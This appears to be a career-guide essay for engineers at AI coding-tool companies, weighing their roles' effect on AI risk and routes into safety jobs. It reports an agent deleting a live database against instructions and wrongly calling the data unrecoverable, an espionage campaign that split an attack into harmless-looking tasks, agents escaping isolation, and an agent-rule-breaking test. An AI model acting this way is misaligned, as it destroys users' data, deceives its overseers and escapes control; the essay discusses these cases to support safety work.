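By the earlier estimates, a harness engineer at a tool company has more than 30 times the effect of an interface designer there, so an employee's choice of team can matter as much as their choice of company.

Security work is probably the safest choice. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful AI systems is beneficial no matter how responsible the company is, but doesn't think the same of jobs such as communications. Security work protects customers' code and passwords, and at a company that trains its own models, it can also stop thieves from taking a model and removing its safeguards.

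Reliability work is harder to classify, because stopping an agent from corrupting files improves safety, but an agent that makes fewer mistakes can also work alone for longer. Anthropic's acceleration began around when Claude became able to do that. An engineer who wants to reduce catastrophic risk should prefer work that makes an agent easier to stop and inspect over work that mainly makes it succeed more often.

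A job's effects can also change over time. An engineer who builds tests to find bugs in an agent may later find that a model team is using the tests as training tasks. 80,000 Hours advises people to notice when a role no longer has the effect they wanted, and has heard of companies steering applicants for risk-reducing jobs towards other roles. One sign is a change in how managers measure success, for instance from customers' complaints to a model's benchmark score.

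Turning down the model-training team may cost an engineer pay or promotion, and the company may simply give the work to somebody else.

### Making the agent safer

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying the product. Lemkin said he had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent then output a message that the data was unrecoverable, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically.

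People have also used coding agents to break into computer systems. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. The attackers split the job into harmless-looking tasks and pretended to be a security firm testing defenses. Claude made up some findings, including passwords that didn't work. Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and it published few technical details that outsiders could check.

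The simplest protection against accidents is to limit what an agent can access. An agent changing a website's layout doesn't need the password to the customer database, and without it the agent can't delete the database, whatever text the model generates.

Having the tool ask before destructive actions also helps, if it doesn't ask too often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programmer who gets 200 requests a day approves most of them out of habit and catches 10 percent of the dangerous ones. If the tool asks only about deletions and other permanent changes, the programmer might get four requests a day and catch 90 percent of the dangerous ones. Even if the tool fails to flag 5 percent of dangerous actions, the programmer would stop 85.5 percent of them (0.95 × 0.9).

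Asking users to confirm actions won't stop an attacker, who will approve everything, so the company has to look for suspicious patterns across many sessions. A company whose tool offers models from several labs may be especially well placed to do this. If an attacker gives some steps to Claude and others to GPT, the company can see the whole attack, even though each lab sees only part of it.

An employee can help by reporting safety incidents involving coding agents. A good report records which model the agent used, what permissions it had, what it did and which safeguard failed. The lab that made the model can then correct it, and other tool companies can check whether their products have the same weakness. Reporting takes engineering time and causes some embarrassment, and a sales team may object to both.

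Most of this work prevents ordinary harm, such as lost data, theft and interrupted business. Some of it could help with catastrophic risk, since limiting access and keeping good records also matter for controlling much more capable agents. But OpenAI's agents found ways around isolation built by a frontier lab, so a method that stops a clumsy agent may not stop a capable one. Attackers can also switch to open models and their own harnesses.

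Safer agents may even speed up AI a little, because customers will use them more. 80,000 Hours says alignment research may also speed up AI, but guesses that much of it still reduces risk on balance. The case for working on product safeguards is strongest if frontier researchers use the agent or other companies adopt the method. Otherwise, the work is still good, but an engineer can expect it to have only a small effect on catastrophic risk.

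### Changing company policy

Two policies matter most for acceleration: which data the company passes to model developers, as Cursor did for Grok, and which customers it serves.

An employee could propose that the company use customers' records for training only with the customers' consent, and that its contracts forbid suppliers from training on those records. The best time to propose this is before the company signs a contract or promises a feature. The company may refuse if a lab offers cheaper access to its models in return for data, and a later owner can reverse the policy.

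Staff have also tried to influence which customers their companies serve. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees asked for limits on military uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Their companies were reportedly negotiating to accept a deal with the US government that Anthropic had rejected. If one company refuses a customer, a competitor may simply take its place, so the signers wanted staff at rival companies to know each other's positions.

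A coding-tool company could decide not to sell to frontier labs. With the inputs used earlier, the labs' use of its tool brings AI forward by about 4.6 hours a year. An employee with a 1 percent chance of persuading the company to stop selling to them would prevent, on average, about 2.7 minutes of acceleration for each year the policy lasted, or about 17 times the effect of the employee's own work. The policy would have little effect at a company with few such customers, and executives will be reluctant to lose the income if there are many.

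Staff sometimes win concessions. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* reports that OpenAI made clarifications and commitments after employees raised concerns, publicly and privately, about its political activities. But OpenAI's staff are hard to replace and journalists pay close attention to them, which gives them more power than a junior engineer has at a small tool company. The junior engineer may be able to talk to the founder directly, though.

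80,000 Hours recommends choosing a few important issues to raise and spending nearly all of one's working time doing the job well, because people take criticism more seriously from a strong performer. It also warns that arguing badly can make colleagues think the case for caution is weak. But someone who waits for the right moment to use their influence may never use it. 80,000 Hours also advises keeping friends outside the company, which makes it easier to notice when this is happening.

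### Signing a letter

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They argued that companies and countries face too much competition to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause.

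Almost nobody from independent coding-tool companies signed. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a GitHub user's copy of the list of signers from July 28, when it had 1,134 entries. All but 18 were from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, and nobody gave Cursor, Cognition, Replit or GitHub as their employer. The closest was an anonymous signer from Imbue, a small company that has released a tool for running coding agents. People who build the labs' own coding tools did sign, including Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, and a member of OpenAI's Codex team.

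This doesn't mean tool-company staff disagreed. The organizers presented the letter as a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, so many people elsewhere probably never thought of signing it. Some may also have joined after July 28.

Signing the petition was less daring than it might seem. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Amodei signed it and that Anthropic publicly supported it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, nearly a quarter of the signers on the July 28 list were anonymous.

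The signers also wanted different things. In their comments, an OpenAI researcher called for a coordinated slowdown, while a colleague in robotics insisted that the United States keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Luke Drago, who had criticized Mechanize's fatalism and now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, warned that many proposals for a pause would give a few people control of AI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the wording for letting people sign without agreeing on how bad the risks are or whether to act now. This wording made the letter popular but left the hardest decisions for later.

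Adding one more name to such a letter does little. Employees of tool companies might achieve more by writing their own letter asking their employers to disclose which user data they share with labs. These employees know more about that data sharing than most people at the labs do, and their employers can act on the request without an international agreement.

### What does whistleblower law cover?

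California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects some people who report catastrophic risks, but it covers hardly anyone at an independent coding-tool company because it applies to "frontier developers". The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

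Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. A model that uses 30 billion parameters per token and trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 2 percent of the threshold. A tool company could train a useful coding model and stay far below the threshold. In January 2026, the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. More companies may have passed the threshold since.

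Even at those companies, the protection for reporting dangers that break no law covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1107*). The danger must also be that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. LawAI thinks the definition of covered employees could include many security staff or only a small safety team, and that courts may have to decide.

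It's unclear whether California's SB 53 protects people who work on Grok Build from retaliation. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines "affiliate" to include companies under common control, but the retaliation section, as FindLaw reproduces it, restricts frontier developers and doesn't mention affiliates. People who work on Grok Build should find out which legal entity employs them before relying on the law.

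California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who tell the government, or someone at the company with authority over the issue, about something they reasonably believe is illegal. It would protect an engineer who reports that a tool company is illegally selling customers' code to a lab, but not one who reports that the company is legally helping a lab move too fast. LawAI also points out that the general law leaves out contractors, and that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect going to the public, even in an emergency. New York's law is broader on contractors and also covers substantial dangers to public health and safety.

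A legal right doesn't prevent retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI fired a safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty discourages others from speaking up. Under SB 53, once a covered employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed them anyway. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so the employee's own lawsuit is the greater deterrent.

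Federal law could eventually fill some of the gaps. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and contractors of AI companies, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). That would probably include coding-tool companies. The bill was still pending in early November. A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state frontier safety laws with federal rules. Its lightest requirements would fall on companies that only use other companies' AI tools, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Anyone planning to disclose something confidential should talk to an employment lawyer first.

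### Resigning in public

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter while at Anthropic, announced his resignation. He had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 150 million views within two days (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*). Anthropic's head of alignment replied that people at the company really did believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance of that within ten years above 10 percent.

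Forlini objects that Coxon gave the public nothing to act on. He named no project to stop, proposed no law and described no specific warning that managers had ignored. Another journalist she quotes said he wasn't a whistleblower, since he revealed no secrets. Coxon did urge other lab researchers to demand different conditions before starting dangerous training runs, but that was little use to anyone outside the labs.

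The criticism is fair, but it leaves out how hard it is to be specific. Evidence such as internal emails may be confidential, and the law might not protect someone who published it. Forlini herself suggests that a message with few details may make it easier for others to speak. She also credits Coxon with giving up his Anthropic shares, which protected him from the charge that he was profiting from what he condemned.

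Daniel Kokotajlo took a similar financial risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a promise never to criticize the company, although refusing could have cost him nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He then founded the AI Futures Project, which extended his influence beyond a single announcement.

A coding-tool employee who resigns in protest would probably get far less attention than someone who leaves a frontier lab, because they can't describe frontier training from the inside. They could still usefully explain, within the limits of their contract, what the company does for frontier labs and what it should stop doing. But resigning ends their chance to change the company from within, so it makes sense to ask for the specific change internally first, while saving enough money to be able to leave.

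## Which jobs reduce AI risk more directly, and how does one move into them?

Some groups that work on AI risk need people who can run coding agents safely and at scale, which many engineers at coding-tool companies already do. Several of these jobs pay well and don't require a research degree. Safety teams inside the frontier labs are more controversial because some people think they do more harm than good.

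Most of the benefit of moving comes from the new job, not from leaving the old one. By the earlier estimates, an average tool-company employee raises extinction risk by about 3 in a billion a year, and an extra safety researcher might lower it by 100 in a billion. If only 60 percent of the safety work is additional, because somebody else might have taken the job, moving would lower the risk by about 63 in a billion. Leaving to write payroll software would lower it by only 3 in a billion. Unless employees think their work is wrong in itself, or their company trains frontier models, they can reasonably stay until they find more useful work.

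### Groups that test AI systems

METR, which ran the trials with programmers and the investigation inside Anthropic, hires software engineers as well as researchers. In job listings from June 2026, METR (2026) offered its technical staff a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116. It was hiring mainly for the team that runs its evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. It valued engineering and getting research done more than scientific expertise. It also offered up to $428,581 for an engineer with at least eight years of cloud infrastructure experience to maintain its cloud systems. These run many thousands of containers at once, each an isolated environment where a model can execute code.

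METR needs engineers because it wants its tests to have a formal role in regulation but can't yet run them at the necessary scale, speed and reliability, according to its August listing *Member of Technical Staff Evaluation Execution*. In its *Security Engineer* listing, METR counts experience building agents as an advantage.

METR applicants can expect some combination of a coding test, paid take-home work, interviews and a paid in-person trial of about two days, according to METR's *Careers*. METR wants technical staff in its Berkeley office three to five days a week and can probably sponsor a US visa. Engineers without a long work history may still have a chance, since an older METR listing, *Senior Software Engineer*, asked for seven years of experience but accepted open-source work that showed the same skill.

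Apollo Research also tests models for dangerous abilities. Redwood Research pioneered AI control, which aims to stop an AI system from doing serious damage even if it tries to. An engineer who has built permission checks for a coding agent has worked on a simple version of that problem. 80,000 Hours recommends both organizations, along with the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI.

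Testing reduces risk only if somebody acts on the results. The founder who started the LessWrong discussion *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* had heard people dismiss evaluation companies as doing the labs' work for them. A lab can use a test to improve its model's score, or cite an outside evaluation as proof that it is responsible and release the model anyway. An applicant should therefore ask whether the group can publish results that a lab dislikes, and whether its findings have ever changed a release.

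### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has jobs that closely match work at a coding-tool company. UK AISI's June 2026 listing, *Software Engineer*, was open to engineers from junior to very senior. One duty was to improve the sandboxes in Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software, so that agents can safely write and run any code. The required skills were mostly good Python, fast and reliable engineering, and clear communication.

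Most offers were between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. The institute also pays 28.97 percent of base salary into a pension, but base salary is only part of the total. At the top level, base salary is £74,605, so the pension contribution is about £21,600.

UK AISI's *Careers* lists a written application, one or two skills tests and two to four interviews for technical jobs. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for these jobs and sponsor their visas, but some roles need a security clearance that usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK.

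Openings come and go quickly. UK AISI's *Misuse Red Team* advertised for engineers and scientists to look for ways to misuse models, but applications closed on September 30. In November, the institute's careers page advertised for a workplace technology engineer. Engineers can also register interest without applying for a specific post. UK AISI's *Expression of Interest* invited people to do this for its team working on cyberattacks and autonomous AI.

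The Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work for the US government. 80,000 Hours lists it among the top alternatives to a frontier lab and notes that both institutes hire for research and governance. It adds that governments struggle to recruit because they can't match AI companies' pay, so a good applicant who accepts less money may make more difference in government.

### Policy organizations

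Some research groups study what governments should do about AI. 80,000 Hours recommends the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Some of their work is technical. For example, if countries agreed to limit the training of large models, somebody would have to work out how inspectors could tell whether a data center was breaking the agreement.

People who build coding tools have knowledge that would help lawmakers write better rules. For example, California's SB 53 doesn't cover a tool company that sends valuable user data to a lab but trains only small models itself. An engineer who has worked on systems that send this kind of data could explain what a disclosure rule should cover and how a company might get around it.

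An engineer can test this path by spending a month writing a short proposal and asking a policy researcher to criticize it. If they don't enjoy the writing, they probably wouldn't enjoy the job.

### The case for joining a lab's safety team

80,000 Hours recommends several kinds of work at frontier labs, including research on alignment and how models work internally, governance research, writing and enforcing rules for releasing models safely, and protecting models from theft. It thinks people can reduce risk in these jobs even if their employer increases it overall. Labs can also offer stronger models, more computing power and direct contact with the people who decide how to build and release them.

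It advises against most other jobs at a lab, including product engineering, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leaders. Moving from Replit to the Claude Code team would not count as a move into safety work.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy in November 2025, after nearly seven years there studying AI risk, to help Anthropic write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He thought this work would matter more as models surpassed people in more areas, and that it suited his background. He had also written about the labs from a distance for years and wanted to see how they really worked.

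Carlsmith recognized that the greatest danger may come from AI systems that ignore their instructions, and that his plan to write better instructions wouldn't help much with those. He still thought the work was worth trying, and that he could move to something else at Anthropic if it went badly.

He agrees with many of the labs' critics. He thinks there is at least a ten percent chance that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's future. He also thinks nobody has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any company try to build it. He still believes Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it can publish safety research on its newest models, support regulation and warn the public with some authority. But he is less sure of this than he would like to be, and he doesn't think his decision depends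 on it, because he thinks someone can do good work inside an organization that is harmful overall.

Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company that he would need its approval only for what he wrote about his work there. He said that if he couldn't write publicly as much as he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave. He also planned to keep his spending low enough that he could afford to leave.

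Carlsmith accepted company shares. Critics thought that anyone judging whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by concluding that it isn't. An Anthropic employee replied that the value of the shares had never seemed to affect such decisions, but people often don't notice their own biases. Carlsmith said he would reconsider as he learned more about the job. An engineer who will help decide whether a model is safe to release has a stronger reason to ask for cash instead of shares than one who maintains servers.

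### The case against it

Joe Rogero always answers "No" when software engineers ask him whether they should work at a frontier lab. He thinks the labs mainly produce research that brings superhuman AI closer, and that most of their safety work either helps them build stronger models or gives them an excuse to continue. He also thinks anyone who joins will face constant pressure to want what the company wants.

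Rogero rejects the usual reasons for joining:

- People say they will warn the public if something goes badly wrong. But labs probably reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, and someone who speaks out can usually do so only once. There may never be one obvious moment to do it.
- People say they will change the company from within. Many safety-minded staff at OpenAI tried and then left, and he doubts that a new recruit can do better.
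- People say they will gain experience. But labs are so selective that anyone they hire for machine-learning research is probably good enough to do useful work elsewhere already.

Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* goes further, arguing that safety research at the labs itself does harm. Techniques for controlling a model also make it easier to sell. Studying a dangerous ability can give other people ideas about how to build it. A visible safety team helps a lab recruit idealists and reassure politicians. Managers can also move safety researchers to product work. Ellen had heard second-hand that this happened at Google DeepMind but couldn't confirm it.

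Safety efforts at AI companies have had mixed results. 80,000 Hours mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers generally regard it as an alignment technique, but it also made chatbots much more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team, reportedly didn't deliver it, and dissolved the team after senior members left in 2024. But in 2023 Anthropic published rules that tied its precautions to how dangerous its models were, and this seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar rules within a year.

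Benjamin, a staff member at 80,000 Hours, replied to Ellen that the organization disagreed. He wrote that it listed lab jobs on its website because they could be the best career step for some readers, even when the jobs weren't in safety. Ellen answered that many visitors would click straight through to an application without reading the organization's warnings, and asked it to put the warnings beside each job. 80,000 Hours had already removed one of the listings she complained about.

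Another participant argued that if safety-minded people stay away, less capable and less worried people will take the jobs, and the labs will become more reckless. Ellen thought that participant was considering each decision separately, and that if everyone concerned about safety stopped recommending the labs, the public might notice and support restrictions. That is possible, but one engineer who declines a job can't count on it.

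### What the disagreement comes down to

Much of the dispute depends on how much a safety researcher lowers risk and how much they speed up AI. By the earlier estimates, an average researcher at a frontier lab raises extinction risk by about 180 in a billion a year by speeding up AI. Suppose a safety researcher there speeds it up a fifth as much, which raises risk by 36 in a billion. They reduce risk overall if their safety work lowers it by 100 in a billion, but increase it if that work lowers it by only 20 in a billion, as Rogero might expect. All of these numbers are guesses, but they show why two people can agree that alignment research speeds up AI and still give opposite advice.

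The type of safety work matters too. *When is AI safety research harmful* points out that safety research can make AI more capable in two ways. It can help people get AI systems to do what they want, and it may require giving a system new abilities, such as a better understanding of human psychology. Whether this does harm depends partly on how hard it is to make AI safe and how much risk the people releasing it are willing to take. A method that makes a model reliable enough to sell, but not to trust with dangerous abilities, could make a reckless company more dangerous. Protecting a model from theft carries much less of this risk.

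Outside groups now have some of the access that used to be a strong reason to join a lab. METR examined private data and scores for unreleased models during its investigation of Anthropic, and UK AISI tells applicants that it gets access to several frontier models before their release. An outside group is therefore usually the better choice for an engineer who wants to run evaluations, because engineers there can criticize a lab without criticizing their employer. A lab makes more sense for work that only its staff can do, such as securing its models or changing how it trains them.

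Anyone considering a job on a lab's safety team should ask how much computing power the team received last year, who can move its members to other work, and what they may publish. The most revealing question is what happened the last time the team wanted to delay a release. 80,000 Hours recommends trusting actions that require sacrifice more than statements, because a company's staff are mostly people who believe in its plans. It also thinks lab jobs suit people who understand AI risk well, question their own work and can resist social pressure.

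### When does a safety start-up reduce risk?

An engineer from a coding-tool company may find a start-up more familiar than a research group. Andon Labs, itself a start-up, suggests judging a start-up's impact as magnitude times direction. If a company grows tenfold, so does the good or harm it does, depending on whether its product makes AI safer or more dangerous.

Participants in *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* disagreed about how often start-ups do good. One thought nearly all of them benefit the world, except a few that bet on building very powerful AI or speeding up AI research. Another claimed that every company founded by safety-minded people had done harm, but later limited this to companies that build general frontier AI. Someone else pointed to Haize Labs and Gray Swan AI, which work on stopping users from bypassing models' safeguards.

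A third participant rated companies as positive if they work on alignment, security, evaluation or understanding models, and as negative if they shorten the time until powerful AI without a compensating benefit. The participant rated Replit and Cursor "neutral / debatable" because they apply AI to a particular problem without making AI more capable in general. That description no longer fits Cursor, which now helps train a frontier lab's models, so a start-up's classification can change within a year or two.

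The founder's own company, Coordinal Research, which aimed to automate safety research, is a hard case. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that safety groups would pay such a company $2 million a year and frontier labs would pay $20 million for almost the same product. Its investors would want it to sell to the labs, and a tool meant to help safety research catch up would then speed up the rest of AI development. A company that helps banks notice when an agent exceeds its permissions has less of a conflict, because its customers pay for the protection itself.

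One participant proposed limiting the temptation by having the start-up sell someone the right to buy it for a billion dollars. Its owners would then gain nothing from making it worth more than that. The participant argued that OpenAI's old limit on investors' profits worked less well, because investors who could earn up to 100 times their money still wanted strategies that might pay that much.

*AI safety needs startups*, by Mawby and Landes, makes the broader case for start-ups. It compares AI to card payments, where the shop's terminal, the payment processor and the bank can all help prevent fraud. A request to an AI system also passes through several companies' software, and each company could add a safeguard. Paying customers also show that a safety product solves a real problem, whereas a research group can spend years on something nobody uses. Mawby is building a safety company, and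 Landes works for BlueDot, which trains founders, so both have an interest in more people following this advice.

Critics replied that safety companies tend to drift from their purpose. A defender of start-ups called Anthropic the strongest example of this, but didn't know of enough others to see a pattern. Others feared that better safeguards would let labs move faster at the same level of risk. Mawby and Landes's side answered that labs race for money and national advantage whether or not they have good safety tools. That may be true of the race overall, but whether a particular product is ready to sell can still depend on a safeguard.

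Apollo Research has become a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. *The case for AGI safety products*, published with the announcement, argues that some products can both earn money and make AGI safer, though it makes this claim less confidently for superintelligence. Apollo will be a test of this argument.

An engineer thinking of joining a start-up can learn the most by asking which customer the company would keep if it could keep only one. If the answer is a lab's model-training team, the job may be closer to the work the engineer wanted to leave.

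### What is experience at a coding-tool company worth?

Experience at a coding-tool company is most useful if it involved running, containing or testing agents. The METR and UK AISI job listings support this table's matches for sandboxes and cloud systems, but the other matches are rougher.

| Work at a coding-tool company | Similar safety work | What the engineer may need to learn |
|---|---|---|
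| Building sandboxes and permission checks | Containing models during tests, AI control | How a capable model might try to get around the checks |
| Running many agents in the cloud | Evaluation systems at METR or UK AISI | The group's own tools, such as Inspect |
| Writing coding benchmarks | Tests for dangerous abilities | Statistics and experimental design |
| Product security | Protecting a lab's models from theft | Defending against governments as well as criminals |
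| Training coding models | Alignment research | Which safety problems are still unsolved |
| Interface design or sales | Operations, communications or policy | The subject itself, and often how to write for officials |

Having worked for a well-known employer also helps an applicant get an interview, and a good salary pays for time to retrain. 80,000 Hours thinks these advantages can matter more than a junior employee's direct effect on the world, because juniors achieve less and have more time to use what they learn. But it warns that colleagues change people's character and beliefs, and it generally advises people to look hard for another way to gain skills before they accept a job they think is harmful.

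### When does "a few more years first" stop making sense?

An engineer who delays moving into safety work loses time they could have spent reducing risk. Suppose safety work will be useful for another H years, and the engineer is considering staying at the tool company for the first T of those years. Suppose also that staying would make them better at safety work, by a fraction g, than starting now would. Waiting is worthwhile only if (1 + g) × (H − T) > H, which means g > T/(H − T).

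| Years until the work stops being useful | Gain needed to justify waiting 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 25% | 43% |
| 5 | 25% | 67% | 150% |
| 3 | 50% | 200% | no gain is enough |

An engineer who thinks dangerous AI is ten years away can reasonably spend two years learning to run large systems, but one who shares Amodei's fear that agents could do catastrophic damage within a year or so would need an extraordinary reason to wait that long. Both cases assume that a safety group would hire the engineer today. If none would, the engineer has to keep learning anyway, but should concentrate on whatever is holding their applications back.

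Building skills is probably no longer a good reason to delay the move if the engineer already meets the requirements in a listing, can't name a skill that another year would add, or has already postponed once. Shares that vest on a known date can justify a short delay, but companies often grant new shares before the old ones have fully vested, so there is often another vesting date to wait for.

### A practical order of steps

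An engineer should start with small projects, which require little commitment and help them find out whether they like the work. They could add a feature to Inspect or publish a test of how agents behave when they encounter a restriction. Anyone who does this while employed should check whether their contract gives the company rights to side projects.

People who lack the background can take BlueDot's part-time course on AGI strategy. Mawby and Landes report that at least four start-ups have come out of it. BlueDot also runs an "Incubator Week" for people who want to found a company. 80,000 Hours offers free individual advice and sometimes introduces people to employers.

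It's better to apply for jobs before the course ends, because a work test can show engineers which skills they lack sooner than the syllabus can. A fellowship, which pays someone to do supervised research for a few months, is most useful for an engineer who is good at building things but has never chosen a research question. Engineers who already meet the requirements in a job listing can usually skip it.

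The last step is to set a date for deciding whether to continue. Without one, a person can spend years preparing to leave while still improving the product.

### One engineer's plan

Hannah is a hypothetical engineer in San Francisco with six years of experience, the last two spent on the harness of an independent coding agent. She knows Python, containers and cloud systems well but has never designed an experiment. She earns $200,000 a year and has $90,000 in savings. She spends $5,000 a month, so she could go a year without pay and still have six months' spending in reserve.

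She can start without resigning. In December she writes 50 small coding tasks in which the agent is forbidden to change a certain folder, although changing it would be the quickest solution. She runs them in Inspect, and one model breaks the rule 10 times. That is a failure rate of 20 percent, but she works out that with only 50 tasks, the true rate for tasks like these could plausibly be from 11 to 33 percent. She adds more tasks, then publishes the code and results. The project teaches her some of the experimental design she lacked and gives her work to show employers.

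From January to March she takes an evening course. In February she applies for ten jobs. METR's cloud job required eight years of experience, so she applies for METR's general technical role, which had no stated minimum. She also applies to UK AISI, where she would earn less and might not qualify for roles that need UK security clearance. She sends the other applications to research groups, two safety start-ups and one lab's security team.

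If each application has a 5 percent chance of success and the results are independent, she has a 40 percent chance of at least one offer from ten applications and a 64 percent chance from twenty. The 5 percent figure is made up, and real results aren't independent. If she fails every work test for the same reason, ten more applications won't help until she fixes the problem.

Hannah would lose $60,000 in company shares, due in April, if she left for a new job in March. At METR, she would make up for that in less than nine months, before tax, because even the lowest salary in its June listing is about $85,500 a year more than she earns now. If the offer came from UK AISI, she could ask to start in May, after receiving the shares.

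She might also get a three-month fellowship that pays $4,000 a month. Taking it would reduce her savings by only $3,000, but she would give up $50,000 in pre-tax salary. She decides to accept it only if employers tell her that her lack of research experience is the problem.

Her review date is June 30, 2027. If she has an offer by then from a group whose work she trusts, she takes it. If she has reached a final interview but has no offer, she continues for another six months. If she hasn't passed any work tests, she asks for feedback and spends the summer working on the weakness that employers mention most. If she dislikes the work, she stops applying, looks for a team at her company that doesn't speed up AI research, and gives part of her salary to people who do safety work well.
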